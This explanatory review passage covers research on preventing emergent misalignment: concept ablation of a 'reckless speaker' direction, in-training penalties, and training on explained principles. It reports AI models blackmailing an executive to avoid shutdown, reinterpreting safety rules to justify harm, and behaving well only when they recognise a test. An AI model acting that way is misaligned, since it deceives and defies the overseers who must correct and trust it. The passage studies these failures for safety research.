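1. Fine-tune the model on the narrow data and let it become misaligned.
2. Compare its internal activity with the original model's to find the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
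3. Return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning, removing those directions from its activity throughout.

A direction here is a pattern in the long list of numbers, h, with which the model represents text at a given layer. If the columns of V are the unwanted directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, removing them gives

h′ = h − VVᵀh

For example, if h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The model has to learn the task from what remains.

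Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment about tenfold. Their method needs a model that is already misaligned, so it cannot prevent a kind of misalignment that nobody has yet produced in a model.

Nadaf looked for the directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same written answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, differences in the model's activity reflected how the speaker was described. The directions he found in four unrelated fields overlapped heavily.

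When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. These results are good evidence that, in this model, emergent misalignment depends on an existing representation of a reckless speaker.

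The treatment also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for following the harmful training fell from 0.902 to zero. Since the task was itself a form of bad conduct, Nadaf cannot tell whether he removed a tendency to misbehave or any ability to portray a bad character. Removing the directions after a model was already misaligned worked less well, eliminating only about 36 per cent of its misalignment. In another study he cites, researchers steered a smaller model away from the unwanted direction during training, and misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent.

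Concept ablation also depends on someone knowing which concept is unwanted. In CoinRun, designers could remove the right-hand wall from an agent's internal representation, which might force it to notice the coin, but they would first have to realise that the agent was relying on the wall. The algorithms that find two meanings in one label are meant to reveal such a problem, so the two approaches could complement each other.

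Designers can also restrict how much fine-tuning changes the model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a penalty for departing from the original model's answers greatly reduced emergent misalignment. But the penalty also stopped the model from learning harmless tasks that required very different answers, much as Armstrong's penalty for unfamiliar situations would rule out useful actions. The paper recommends mixing carefully selected safety examples into the training data instead.

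### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Developers usually teach good conduct by example, but examples alone may not show the reason for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining the reasons helps. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal unethically. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. It could use the affair to blackmail him.

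| Training data | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

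The last result is the most striking because the model was trained on conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet it then behaved better when it had to act for itself. It also did best in a broader audit of misconduct.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, however. Claude had rewritten the advice to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasoning in the answers.

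In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. When they used this kind of training before reinforcement learning, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues tested a similar approach on two Qwen models, using a specification that explained why a model should not cling to its own survival or goals. Training on documents about the specification and then fine-tuning on examples reduced misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent. Training on the documents alone was also much less effective than the combination. With enough examples, though, the second model did about as well without the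 documents.

They also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. Of three specifications containing the same five rules, one stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at stopping models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20 per cent of the time with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the narrower rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. Explaining the purpose of a rule seems to make a model less likely to misuse the rule's wording.

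The two studies are not independent, because they share several researchers and use similar tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) supports the broader point that an earlier stage of training can limit what a model learns from later data. In its best-reported example, which involved fine-tuning on risky advice, the earlier training reduced misconduct on other subjects from 41 to 17 per cent. A simpler method worked about as well on other subjects and better on the subject of the fine-tuning. It instructs the model to misbehave during the harmful training, so that the model is less likely to misbehave without the instruction.

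All these methods teach principles a developer chose in advance, which is a different task from learning the unknown norms of a local community.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results on conduct are harder to trust than results on ability, because a model that detects an honesty test can score well by answering honestly only during the test, while detecting a mathematics test doesn't remove the need to solve the problems. This can happen without the model planning to deceive, since a test question may resemble text in which the ethical answer is obvious.

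Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on situations that resemble the test can hide misconduct without removing much of it. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Their advice conversations are less open to this objection because they look so different from the test, but they might still have taught the model to recognise an ethical test rather than to behave well in general.

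Realistic scenarios help only partly. People rated a sample of Petrova and Burden's scenarios 4.1 out of 5 for realism on average, but a model may notice signs of a test that people miss. Scoring is also difficult, because the language model that judged the answers mostly agreed with people about the scores but often disagreed with them about which faults an answer contained.

Conversations from actual use provide a better check. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations in OpenAI's study used such data, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over all 53, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The gap could arise if the model behaved better when it recognised a test, or if ordinary conversations left less room for improvement. Either way, 3.6 points is probably the better guide to how much the training would help in everyday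 use.

A bad test result is usually more informative than a good one, because a model that recognises a test has more reason to behave well than badly. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic changed its safety training after tests of its Claude 4 models revealed problems including blackmail and a greater susceptibility to harmful instructions.
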